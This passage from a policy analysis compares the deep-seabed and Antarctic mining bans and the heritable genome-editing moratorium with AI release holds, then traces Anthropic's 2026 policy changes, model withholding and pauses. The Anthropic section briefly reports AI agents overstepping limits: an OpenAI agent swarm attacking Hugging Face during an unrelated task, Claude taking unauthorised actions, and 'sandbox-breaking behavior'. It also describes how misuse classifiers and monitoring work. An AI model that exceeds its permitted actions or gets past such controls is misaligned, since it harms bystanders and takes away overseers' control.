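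Other governments dispute the American position on international law. In its *USA statement for ISA Assembly July 2025* (2025), the American delegation denied that its long participation in the Authority's work amounted to accepting the Convention's seabed rules as customary law, which would bind even countries outside the treaty. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, China, backed by Brazil and France, replied that no state had opposed the General Assembly's 1970 declaration that the seabed is the common heritage of mankind. China relied on the declaration rather than the stronger 1969 moratorium, which 28 states had voted against, including those it most needed to restrain. Though weaker, the declaration was more useful in 2025 because no state had opposed it.

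The Authority has little power over the United States but some over the company, whose Nauruan and Tongan subsidiaries hold contracts with it. In July 2025 the Authority's Council began investigating whether contractors, including these two, were meeting their obligations, and the investigation could put their contracts at risk. The company may decide that an American permit is worth more than those contracts.

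Nobody has mined the deep seabed commercially in the 57 years since the moratorium. This is weak evidence that the moratorium worked, because mining would have lost money for most of that time. The Metals Company is still developing its commercial collection system. More telling evidence comes from the United States, which had never accepted the ban and already had a law for issuing licences. Once its government wanted the metals badly enough, companies applied within weeks.

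### The Antarctic ban

The Antarctic Treaty states agreed on rules for mining before they banned it. In 1988 they adopted a minerals convention that, according to the Wikipedia article *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (2020), would have allowed mining controlled and taxed by an international body similar to the Seabed Authority. Australia and France refused to join in 1989, and the convention could not take effect without them.

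Negotiators started again and signed the Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty (the Madrid Protocol) in Madrid in October 1991. It also covers environmental assessment, wildlife, waste and marine pollution. A retrospective in MercoPress (2021) suggests that a change of British prime minister may have made agreement easier, because John Major was less connected to the abandoned convention than his predecessor.

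Article 7 prohibits any activity relating to mineral resources except scientific research. Unlike the seabed resolution, it binds the states that ratified it, and it covers prospecting as well as extraction. Under Article 25(5), the ban continues unless a binding legal regime on Antarctic mining is in force that includes an agreed way of deciding whether any mining is acceptable and, if so, on what conditions. Under such a regime, every mining proposal might still be rejected.

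The procedure for amending the ban changes in 2048, which is often mistaken for the year the ban expires. Until then, every consultative party (a state with a vote at Treaty meetings) must agree to any change, according to the British government's notes to the *Antarctic Act 2013* (2013). From 2048 any of them can call a review conference, which could adopt a change by majority if that majority included three quarters of the states that were consultative parties in 1991. Three quarters of the current consultative parties, including every one of the 1991 group, would then have to ratify it. There were 26 states in that group, according to the Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty, so each of the 26 will still have a veto after 2048. Even a successful amendment could not lift the ban until the binding regime was in force.

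Any party may leave the Protocol if a review conference adopts a change to the ban and the change has not entered into force within three years. The withdrawal takes effect two years after the party gives notice, so a change adopted in 2048 could lead to the first departures in 2053. This limits the power of the veto, because a state that blocks a change most others want risks driving them out. But a state that wants to leave must first persuade most of the others, including at least 20 of the 1991 group, to adopt a change.

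The parties reaffirmed the ban by consensus in 2016. That year, *The Madrid Protocol at 25*, an article in The Strategist, which is published by an Australian security think tank, warned that Russia, China and Belarus had spoken publicly of a future interest in Antarctic resources. As with the seabed moratorium, members have so far given up little by keeping the ban, because thick ice covers nearly all of the continent's rock and the same minerals are far cheaper to mine elsewhere. Higher mineral prices or better technology would put much more pressure on the Protocol than it has faced in the last 35 years.

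### How the exit conditions differ

| | Seabed resolution (1969) | Law of the Sea Convention and 1994 agreement | Madrid Protocol (1991) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that the regime exists? | The text names nobody | The Authority's Council, which adopts the mining code by consensus | The consultative parties, who must agree on a binding regime and bring it into force |
| What happens if talks stall? | The moratorium continues on paper | After two years, a company can seek provisional approval without a code | The ban continues |
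| Who can leave? | It binds nobody, so nobody has to leave | Any party, on a year's notice; the United States never joined | Any party, but only after an adopted change to the ban has failed to enter into force |

The resolution's exit condition is so vague that states could reasonably disagree about whether it had been met. A lawyer could argue that the international regime came into existence in 1994, when the Authority opened, or that it will not exist until there is a mining code. Under an equally vague clause, an AI developer could claim that any new treaty or institute met the condition. Article 25(5) is much harder to interpret so loosely, because it requires the regime to be binding, in force and able to reject a mine. An AI policy could borrow this wording almost directly, although it would also have to specify how to verify compliance.

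Under the Antarctic treaty, stalled talks keep the ban in place, so a state that opposes mining can simply refuse to agree on a regime. Under the seabed treaty, the two-year rule lets a state that wants mining benefit from delay. One Council member can block the mining code, and after the deadline another can request approval to mine without it. The result could be mining with no detailed rules. For AI, a deadline that triggered an independent review would be safer than one that allowed release without agreed rules.

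Membership probably mattered more than any of this wording. The United States, Russia and China are all consultative parties in Antarctica, and each has a veto over lifting the ban. The United States did not join the seabed treaty, however, and had its own licensing system ready. Even the best exit clause would not have stopped it, because a treaty does not bind a state that has not joined.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

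Governments can detect mining more easily than they can detect the running or copying of a language model. A ship collecting nodules has to work in a known area for months, then unload at a port and send its cargo to a refinery, so other countries have several chances to refuse the cargo. An Antarctic mine would need years of construction, and the Antarctic Treaty lets its consultative parties inspect one another's stations. A language model can run in an ordinary-looking data centre, and an employee can copy its weights onto a portable drive.

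The contrast with mining is smaller for general release. The public would notice a model being sold to it, so a ban would be fairly easy to check, at least for models released under their own names. Restricted release to a few customers under confidentiality agreements would be harder to detect, and internal deployment harder still. The mining bans offer little guidance on these two cases because no one has had to enforce them against a mine hidden from everyone but its owner.

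The two bans also forbid different amounts of preparation, and the stricter one is the closer match for AI. A seabed mining company may explore under contract for decades and still need a ship, a collector and a refinery before it has any metal to sell, which gives regulators time to react. An AI company that has trained and tested a model has almost nothing left to build. If a policy blocks only release, the company can have a finished product ready when the talks stall, and investors who want it sold. The Metals Company's years of exploration created similar pressure with a much less finished product. The Antarctic states avoided this pressure by banning prospecting too, which in AI would mean restricting development as well as release.

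Waiting also harms an AI developer more than a mining company. A mining company that waits loses time and interest on its investment, but the nodules will still be there in 2050 unless someone else takes them. A withheld model may be obsolete within a year or two, when a rival's newer system can do the same work. An AI hold would therefore come under pressure much sooner than either mining ban did, and the history of those bans provides little evidence of whether it would survive.

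The boundary dispute of 1969 has a close parallel in AI. A ban on releasing dangerous models needs a definition of "dangerous", and a developer could release a model just below the threshold, or rush one out before the rule took effect, much as Phillips expected states to extend their claims. States could settle the seabed's boundary once, as a line on a map, but someone would have to keep revising a capability threshold while the ban was in force, because the tests it depends on go out of date as models and the tools around them improve.

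## Heritable genome editing: a moratorium kept by scientists and tested by firms

Governments wrote both mining bans, but scientists started the norm against making babies from edited embryos. They could enforce it only by disapproving of anyone who broke it. One scientist did so in 2018, and several companies now hope the norm will end.

Genome editing means changing DNA at a chosen place, and a tool called CRISPR has made it much easier. A patient's children don't inherit edits to the patient's blood cells, but an edit to an early embryo can reach every cell of the resulting child, including the eggs or sperm, so the child's descendants can inherit it. Heritable editing means using an edited embryo to start a pregnancy. Like publishing a model's weights, it is hard to reverse, and its effects can cross borders.

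### The 2015 statement

In December 2015, the national science academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit on gene editing in Washington. In the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), the organising committee concluded that clinical use of heritable editing would be irresponsible "unless and until" researchers had resolved the safety and efficacy issues and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. Any use would also need regulatory oversight. The committee counted clinical trials as clinical use, so these conditions also applied to pregnancies started for research. Laboratory work on embryos could continue.

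The statement put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to go ahead. The committee judged that no proposed use met the conditions yet, and it asked for regular reviews and a permanent international forum. But it didn't specify who would decide when the conditions had been met, what error rate would be safe, or whose agreement would make a consensus.

In February 2017, a committee of the American academies published a longer report. It recommended neither immediate heritable editing nor a moratorium, according to Zou, Li and Tao (2025), in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*. It suggested that doctors might one day use the technique against certain serious diseases, under strict oversight. The German Ethics Council noticed a change in experts' wording, which *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?* describes as a move from "impermissible as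 long as" the risks were undetermined to "permissible if" they were accurately determined. The two rules are logically almost the same, but readers who want to go ahead will probably find the second more encouraging because it reads like a list of things to do.

### What He Jiankui thought the rules allowed

He Jiankui, a biologist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, treated the 2017 report as permission. MIT Technology Review's *Who has the authority to say yes or no to gene-modified babies?* reports that a month after it came out, he wrote an ethical argument for hospital reviewers that relied on the American academies' authority. He wanted to edit the CCR5 gene in the embryos of couples affected by HIV so their children would resist infection.

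Seven couples took part, and He Jiankui injected 31 embryos, reporting that the editing worked in about 70% of them. One woman gave birth to twin girls in 2018, but neither seems to have the exact deletion that might protect her (Greely, 2021, *Henry T Greely on He Jiankui’s CRISPR babies*). The news broke that November, on the eve of a second summit in Hong Kong. Over dinner there, the bioethicist Alta Charo asked He Jiankui whether he understood the principles in the 2017 report and a similar British one. He replied, "I absolutely feel like I complied with all the criteria."

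The criteria contradict this claim. The American academies had required, among other things, that no other treatment be available. At the summit, the chemist David Liu pointed out that clinics can already wash sperm to stop a father passing on HIV. There was plainly no societal consensus either. Yet He Jiankui was not alone in reading the academies' work as conditional permission. *Ethics assessment in research proposals adopting CRISPR technology*, a paper independent of his experiment, also describes the academies as giving the "go ahead" to altering embryos if numerous conditions hold.

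Clearer criteria would have made his reading harder to defend, but someone would still have had to judge whether his work met them. His hospital's ethics committee should have done so, but it failed to follow the regulations. Zou and colleagues report that a Chinese professor complained that members of such committees often lack relevant training and hold several posts at the institution they review. An AI developer's internal review board could have the same weaknesses.

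His peers were the other possible check. *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’ behind the world's first gene-edited babies* (Cohen, 2019) reports that a public relations specialist who worked for him later listed about five dozen outsiders who had known or suspected what he was doing while it was still secret from the public. They included a Nobel laureate and some of the people who had written the American report. Some criticised him sharply, while others seem to have welcomed the plan or done nothing. David Baltimore, who chaired the summit, called the affair "a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community" and blamed a lack of transparency. Scientists had no clear duty to report such a plan, and the profession had no body with the power to stop it.

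### China's response

A 2003 Chinese guideline forbade what He Jiankui did but specified no charge or sentence. In December 2019, a court instead convicted him under a criminal law against unlicensed medical practice and sentenced him to three years in prison. The state news agency reported that the court blamed him for using techniques whose safety and efficacy were unproven. Lei and Qiu (2020), in *Chinese Bioethicists*, complained that the reported wording was ambiguous. A reader could take it to mean that he had acted too early and that the same experiment would be acceptable with better tools.

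In 2020, Chinese legislators closed the legal gap by adding an article on research with human embryos and genomes to the Civil Code and making it a crime to implant edited embryos. In 2024, the medical subcommittee of China's national ethics body issued guidelines that allow no clinical research on heritable editing until safety and efficacy are settled and there is a broad social consensus. Although the scientists' rule had failed to stop one of their own, the government took much of its policy's text from the 2015 summit statement, and the guidelines are similarly vague about what counts as consensus.

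He Jiankui went back to editing embryos in the laboratory after his release from prison. He told a Japanese newspaper that he was following international rules and that society would eventually accept such work, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Challenging bioethical taboos* (2024).

### The moratorium proposed in 2019

In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists, including the CRISPR pioneers Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, asked governments to restrain heritable genome editing after the profession had failed to restrain itself. They made the request in *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing*, by Lander, Baylis and colleagues, published in Nature.

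CRISPR experts proposed that countries publicly promise to allow no clinical use of heritable genome editing for a fixed period. Five years "might be appropriate", they said, as quoted in MIT Technology Review's *CRISPR experts are calling for a global moratorium on heritable gene editing* (2019). After that, a country could permit a particular use if it first gave public notice, consulted other countries, and then decided that the use was justified and that its society broadly agreed.

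A fixed period is hard to misread, because anyone can check the date. The notice requirement would also have made a surprise like the one in Hong Kong a breach in itself, whatever the merits of the experiment. But under an international exit condition for AI, establishing the international framework would end the hold, whereas for Lander and colleagues the framework was the set of national promises that would keep the hold in place. Each country kept the right to end its own part. It would have had to hear from other countries first, but none of them had a veto. The most optimistic government could therefore still decide for everybody, as the unilateralist's curse predicts.

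The proposal had no explicit penalties, as The Transmitter's *Prominent scientists call for ban on human gene editing* noted. Critics quoted in BioNews' *Call for temporary ban on heritable genome editing in humans* said a moratorium would not have deterred He Jiankui, who had acted secretively and against a clear consensus. They were probably right about him, but the moratorium was addressed to governments, which can back a promise with criminal law, as China had not done with its guideline.

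Victor Dzau, the president of the US National Academy of Medicine, worried that calls for a moratorium implied the objections would one day recede, when nobody had worked out what evidence would be enough. "What, specifically, would you need for a green light?" he asked in *For rules on creating CRISPR babies from edited embryos scientists call a do-over* (2019). The American academies and Britain's Royal Society set up an international commission to answer that question.

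### A route to clinical use

The commission, with members from ten countries, reported in 2020 and made 11 recommendations for moving heritable editing from the laboratory to the clinic and supervising its use there. One of the hardest problems is mosaicism. CRISPR may edit only some of an embryo's cells, or change them in different ways. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing before it implants the embryo, so a good result from those cells does not show that the rest are sound. The commission found it "difficult to envision" a method that could check them all, according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026).

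Falsely claiming to have passed a test of this kind is much harder than falsely claiming that "the safety issues have been resolved", because other laboratories can ask to see the method. The test also shows that a specific exit condition can keep a hold in place for a long time without any diplomatic failure. AI testers face a related problem, because a model's good behaviour in a sample of answers does not prove that it will behave well elsewhere.

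Critics of the commission's approach could fairly object that describing how heritable editing could reach the clinic makes it look as though its use has already been accepted. The shift towards planning for clinical use had begun earlier, when the organisers of the 2018 summit wrote, days after He Jiankui's announcement, that trials were still too risky but that it was time to define a "translational pathway" towards them. In 2021, the International Society for Stem Cell Research moved heritable editing from its "prohibited" category to "currently not permitted".

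An 18-member advisory committee of the World Health Organization published a governance framework in 2021, with ethical principles and suggestions for global oversight. The framework was advice that governments were free to ignore. The organisers of a third summit, in London in 2023, found that researchers had not shown heritable genome editing to be safe and effective and that the public debate was unfinished. If governments had started a five-year moratorium in March 2019, it would have expired a year after that finding.

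In May 2025, three organisations in cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium. In an editorial that month, their leaders estimated that the research needed to understand the risks would take "much more than a decade". By that estimate, the moratorium would end before the research was finished, unless governments renewed it or added a condition for lifting it.

### The companies

By then, investors were interested. Bootstrap Bio, a Californian company founded around the end of 2023, wanted to prevent disease but also advertised genes for height and intelligence. Manhattan Genomics, in New York, said it would end inherited diseases. Both have since closed because of money problems and internal conflict, according to a WIRED article republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, a watchdog group that opposes heritable genome editing.

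The San Francisco company Preventive has raised about $30 million. Its backers include Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, according to Business Standard (2025). The company says it will not start human trials until it has established that the editing is safe. Its co-founder Lucas Harrington told Michigan Public (2025) that people had been "burying our head in the sand" about a subject they found too controversial.

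Cathy Tie, who co-founded Manhattan Genomics, now runs Origin Genomics. The company tests its editing tools on cells taken from donated embryos and says it will operate only in the United States. Tie hopes to gather enough data to persuade Congress to lift the American ban, according to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy babies* (2026). She promises independent oversight, but most of the evidence for lifting the ban would still come from a company whose business depends on lifting it. Robin Lovell-Badge, a British biologist who helped organise all three summits, fears that Origin will hurry into a mistake that sets the field back.

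Estimates of how long the work will take seem to vary with people's attitude to it. Max Berry, a co-founder of the company Nucleostream, told a meeting in Berkeley in June 2025 that a well-funded team could probably implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months. That month, the fertility specialist Paula Amato, who later became an adviser to Preventive, said the technology was three to five years from being ready for patients. The three organisations that wanted a moratorium had estimated that the necessary research would take more than ten years. A rule of "wait until it is safe" could therefore produce very different dates, even if all of these people are honest.

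### What has held the line

No other scientist appears to have announced the birth of edited babies since He Jiankui, so his violation did not end the norm. The Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov wanted to edit a gene for deafness and argued that parents should decide, but he did not get approval from the Russian authorities and had not gone ahead when Zou and colleagues wrote. As of September 2026, the American companies were still working in the laboratory.

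This is weaker evidence for the norm than it looks, because most people have lost little by waiting. A couple who carry a genetic disease can usually make several embryos by IVF and choose a healthy one. A 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders found that fewer than a dozen American births a year might involve parents who were all but certain to pass a disorder to every embryo. The numbers are larger elsewhere, and perhaps thousands of such couples in sub-Saharan Africa are at risk of having children with sickle cell disease. Berry concluded that the real market was enhancement. If editing for intelligence ever worked, the restraint would face far more commercial pressure. Withholding frontier AI models would face commercial pressure now, because they already have paying customers.

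National law has probably done more than professional opinion to restrain the companies. An American clinical trial using edited embryos would need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but for about a decade Congress has included a paragraph in its yearly spending bills that stops the agency from considering such proposals. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science policy at Arizona State University, told Undark that this paragraph had "held a line" and bought time for debate. Manhattan Genomics campaigned to revise it, which suggests that the company took it seriously. But Congress must renew the paragraph every year, whereas the Antarctic mining ban continues until states bring a replacement regime into force. If Congress left it out of one bill, the decision would pass to the FDA, a national regulator.

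Patents also let private institutions restrict heritable editing. The Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts, licenses two of the newer and more accurate forms of CRISPR, and its written licences forbid heritable uses. A company that ignored this ban would risk a lawsuit, at least where the patents apply.

Neither the spending bills nor the licences stop a company from working abroad. Preventive has considered working in the United Arab Emirates, and Bootstrap Bio talked about testing gene editing on adults in Próspera, a lightly regulated zone in Honduras. A survey of 96 countries, published in 2020, found that none allowed heritable editing and 70 had clear policies against it. That leaves up to 26 countries that may have no firm prohibition, and customers could travel to a clinic in any of them. Charo calls this "genome-editing tourism" and says it is what she fears next.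 Rumiana Yotova, an international lawyer at Cambridge, has argued that governments should agree on minimum standards before anyone uses embryo editing, which is close to an international exit condition.

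## Anthropic: a dropped pledge, a withheld model and a pause on releases

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, writes its own rules for withholding AI systems and can change them. By contrast, scientific academies wrote most of the early rules on heritable genome editing, before companies became involved. In 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause, kept one model from the public for about four months, and then paused the general release of others.

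### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy assigned each model an AI Safety Level (ASL) based on its dangerous capabilities, and higher levels required stronger safeguards. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the company committed not to release a model that was too risky until it had sufficient safeguards.

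The first serious test came in May 2025, when Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4. In TIME's *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic*, the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said Anthropic could not rule out that the model would help a novice terrorist make a far more destructive weapon than he could otherwise. Anthropic therefore applied its ASL-3 safeguards, including tighter security and extra systems to detect and refuse dangerous requests. It applied these stricter rules without first establishing that the model was dangerous, which is how supporters of default non-deployment want the burden of proof to work. The release was not held up for long because Anthropic had prepared the safeguards in advance. The company considers this an advantage of the policy, since a developer that would lose sales if its safeguards were late has a reason to build them early.

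By then Anthropic had already loosened another promise. In 2023 it had promised to define ASL-4, including its early-warning tests, before training any ASL-3 model. The policy in force when it launched Opus 4 had general thresholds for ASL-4 but no detailed warning tests. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 version was outdated and pointed to a revision from October 2024. Anthropic had disclosed the change, but in a marked-up PDF linked from its page of past versions. Nobody outside the company had to approve the change. TIME pointed out that Anthropic itself judged whether it was complying, and that the only outside penalty for a breach was possible damage to its reputation.

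Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's reason is the collective action problem among developers, which can be a good reason, as the worked example with rivals who release anyway showed. But the new policy leaves Anthropic to judge its own lead, which may rarely be large enough. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report.

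Anthropic has replaced the pledge with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out its plans for safeguards, and a Risk Report, published every three to six months. The reports should be candid about dangerous models, even those that add little to the danger from rivals' models. Senior executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, can veto a large advance in capabilities at certain points. The blogger thezvi concluded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new version was a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time.

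The new version also separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks every developer should have to do. On security, for example, it recommends that the whole industry protect its models against insiders, including chief executives. thezvi argues that if the industry recommendations describe what it would take to keep the world safe, a company that does less is not doing enough. Anthropic could accept this and still reply that it cannot make up the shortfall alone. That reply is weaker when Anthropic is in the lead, because no competitor is then pushing it to move faster. The forecaster Peter Wildeford has argued that if Anthropic does not meet its own recommendations even when it leads, its experiment in voluntary self-governance has largely failed.

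Anthropic wrote a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with California's Senate Bill 53, so departing from the Responsible Scaling Policy may have no legal consequences. No international body appears to have been involved in the original pledge or its replacement.

### Claude Mythos Preview

By Amodei's account, Anthropic had already trained a model of a new and more powerful class, called Mythos, in February 2026. Although it dropped the pledge that month, it held the model back. When it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, it said the model could find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical software, and it limited access to selected partners, according to Bloomberg (2026).

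A tool that finds flaws in software helps both the people who maintain the software and criminals who want to break into it. Defenders need time to write a repair and get users to install it, while an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw. Restricted release was meant to give defenders a head start. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), a Chinese account, describes how a few partners used the model to test and strengthen cyber defences. The announcement also alarmed people without access. British officials and UK financial leaders hurried to draw up a plan, according to Gizmodo.

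Some evidence suggests that early access helps defenders. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, worked with a series of Claude models throughout 2026. One of its engineers, quoted in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), said that each round had left fewer and subtler bugs to find. He was praising a new product at its launch, so he is hardly neutral, but his account matches what a restricted release should produce if it works.

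The public had to wait until June. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October Amodei described this as a four-month delay and listed it among nine decisions in which Anthropic had put safety first. He was answering Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate who had accused the company of caring mainly about winning the race to superintelligence, pointing to its enormous purchases of computing power and its revised safety commitments, among other things. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software engineer's critical blog post, quotes Amodei's reply that by holding Mythos back Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

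The four months probably overstate how long Anthropic held the model back, because they run from the end of training to general release and Anthropic would have needed some of that time for testing and preparation anyway. Still, Anthropic had a finished product that customers wanted and chose to sell it to very few of them. The decision was consistent with version 3.0 of its policy, because Anthropic believed it had a substantial lead at the time. Mythos is therefore weak evidence of what the company would do with an equally dangerous model if a rival were a week behind.

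Anthropic partly ended the hold on 9 June, when it released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It described Fable 5 as a Mythos-class model that it had made safe for general use, and Fable 5's users did not get the cybersecurity capabilities. Mythos 5, the version without those safeguards, had only a very limited release through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for partners.

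Anthropic itself had set the condition for release, that its protections against cyber misuse be ready, and in June it decided that they were. No regulator or international body had to agree. The method is still useful for anyone designing a withholding policy. The company split one system in two, so the public got most of the benefits while the most dangerous capabilities stayed on restricted release. This reduces what is lost by withholding a system, but it works only if users cannot get past the safeguards.

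### The American order against Fable 5

About a week before the launch, President Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to give the government new models 30 days before general release. He divided the testing among several security agencies, including the National Security Agency, according to *AISN #75*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. The government could have had Fable for the full 30 days only if Anthropic had handed it over before Trump signed the order.

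In an essay on 10 June, Amodei called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). Two days later Anthropic cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, saying the Trump administration had ordered it to block foreign access to them (*Dario Amodei’s Warnings About His Own Products Come Back to Bite Him*, 2026). The Pentagon's chief information officer publicly supported the order. The AI researcher Gary Marcus called the order "wildly overdramatic and also counterproductive", and Yann LeCun, another AI researcher, blamed Amodei for frightening people about his own products.

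The Center for AI Safety explained that a government might worry about Fable because Anthropic itself had judged the version without safeguards too dangerous for the public. If users could easily defeat the safeguards, they would have much the same hacking tool. That is a reasonable ground for a hold, but a block on foreign access does not match the danger very well, since an American criminal who got past the safeguards could do as much damage as a foreign one. Foreign customers lost the model because of a decision by a government that does not answer to them.

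The order is the clearest case in 2026 of a government, rather than a developer, taking one of Anthropic's models off the market. It came after release, so it did not make withholding the default. Techzine asked what the government would do if another laboratory reached the same level, which a single order against one company could not settle. The block was temporary, and Goel reports in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* that by November customers could buy a newer version, Fable 5.2, through Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

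### The case for slowing down

In September, Amodei went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly, though without halting training or technical progress. He gave two reasons. Since about the summer, AI had been speeding up the development of its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. And in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with their task. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet by hijacking computers on a huge scale, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

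He also said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so researchers could have learned little from them about controlling dangerous systems. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks that even one or two extra years spent on the much more informative models of 2026 could greatly reduce the risk. This is a plausible reason to think that researchers would learn more during a hold now than they would have in 2023. But it supports slower development more directly than delayed release, because most of the learning takes place inside the companies.

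His plan has three steps. First, each frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access like an employee's. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, taking seriously how hard it is to check compliance. Anthropic committed unilaterally to the first step and has since begun working with evaluators. The remaining steps depend on other companies and governments.

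### The pause on general release

On 9 November Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5.2 is on general release, but programs called classifiers check what users ask it to do. If a classifier detects a high-risk hacking task or most kinds of biology research, an older Claude model answers instead. Organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Help Net Security also reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute, METR and another outside group tested the underlying model before release.

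The classifiers in Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than those in the previous version. Anthropic said that they were just as robust and that the change spared legitimate users. During training, it also deliberately kept the model at the level of Opus 5.5, an earlier model, in some abilities that could directly speed up AI development, according to Mynavi News' *「Claude Fable 5.2」「Mythos 5.2」発表 性能と速度を向上、API料金は20％引き下げ* (2026). This keeps a dangerous capability from the public and, unlike a release rule, also from the developer's own staff.

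Three weeks later, on 30 November, Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Amodei wrote that Anthropic had recently "paused the general release of new frontier models (pushing back some model launches)" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which it had found were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company had also delayed full internal deployment of one frontier model, limiting its use while staff continued testing and strengthened monitoring and controls.

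Press accounts of this differed widely because Amodei announced a separate delay in training at the same time. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, treated the two as one and described the training delay as a pause in releasing the next model. Johnson quoted the right passage but reported that the release, rather than the training, would be delayed by six weeks. The Associated Press covered only the training delay. Scripps News, carrying a CNN report, and Business Today, in *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, correctly described two measures.

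As Amodei worded it, the release pause has no end date and lasts until the classifiers meet Anthropic's standard for more capable models. That condition is more specific than a promise to wait until a model is safe, but Amodei gave no figure for how often a classifier may fail and named nobody outside the company who would confirm the result. The pause applies to general release, so existing models stay on sale, and his wording does not rule out restricted release of a new model to verified organisations.

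The pause may cover every new frontier model or only some. Business Today and Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* report that it affects some models or launches. Amodei's sentence most naturally means that Anthropic has stopped general release of models more capable than those already on sale, which has delayed several planned launches. On that reading, Anthropic could have released Fable 5.2 before the pause began, or it could have judged its classifiers good enough for that model but not for a stronger one. Both explanations are consistent with what the company said about Fable 5.2's safeguards. Outsiders cannot tell which is correct, because Anthropic has not published a list of the delayed models or the pause's start date.

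| Measure | What it restricts | What remains allowed | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | Sale of existing models; the passage does not rule out restricted release | Misuse classifiers that meet Anthropic's standard |
| Internal limit | Full internal use of one frontier model | Limited internal use | More testing and stronger monitoring and controls |
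| Training delay | Pretraining of the next frontier model | Smaller-scale research and development | Safety and security progress that satisfies Anthropic, in January at the earliest |
| 14-day wait | Use of a new frontier model to improve its successors' capabilities | Security, alignment and safety research, once Anthropic clears the model for internal use | The passage of 14 days after training |

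### The training delay and the 14-day wait

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns from a vast amount of text. Anthropic delayed it to improve the security of its model weights and alignment (how well a model follows human intentions and values). Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) notes that the delay does not affect the models already available.

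The company says it is using the time to move more than 100 technical employees from building models to working on safety and security, in addition to dozens it had already moved. It has also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. These measures deal with theft and loss of control inside the company.

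Amodei calls six weeks substantial because American developers are usually only a few months apart and six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese companies kept working at the same pace, the delay would cut that lead by between an eighth and a quarter. Tech Trenches argues that no outsider can check that a pause took place, since nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule and the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough.

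The blog offers one piece of evidence in the company's favour, a prospectus filed on 26 October, before its flotation. In it, Anthropic told investors that it was delaying pretraining of a new model "for more than a month". The delay was probably real, because a false statement in the prospectus could have brought legal trouble. The prospectus also shows that Anthropic had made the decision at least a month before Amodei presented it to the public.

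This was the company's second slowdown in a few months. In the summer it had paused some training after Claude took unauthorised actions, and it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Criteria for each team are harder to fudge than a general judgment that progress is satisfactory, although here too Anthropic set them and judged the results.

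The 14-day wait is aimed at recursive self-improvement. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment and says the company could lengthen the wait. He wants legislation to require 60 to 90 days from every developer whose new model is significantly more capable. The Associated Press reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers believed the speedup was largely due to help from AI.

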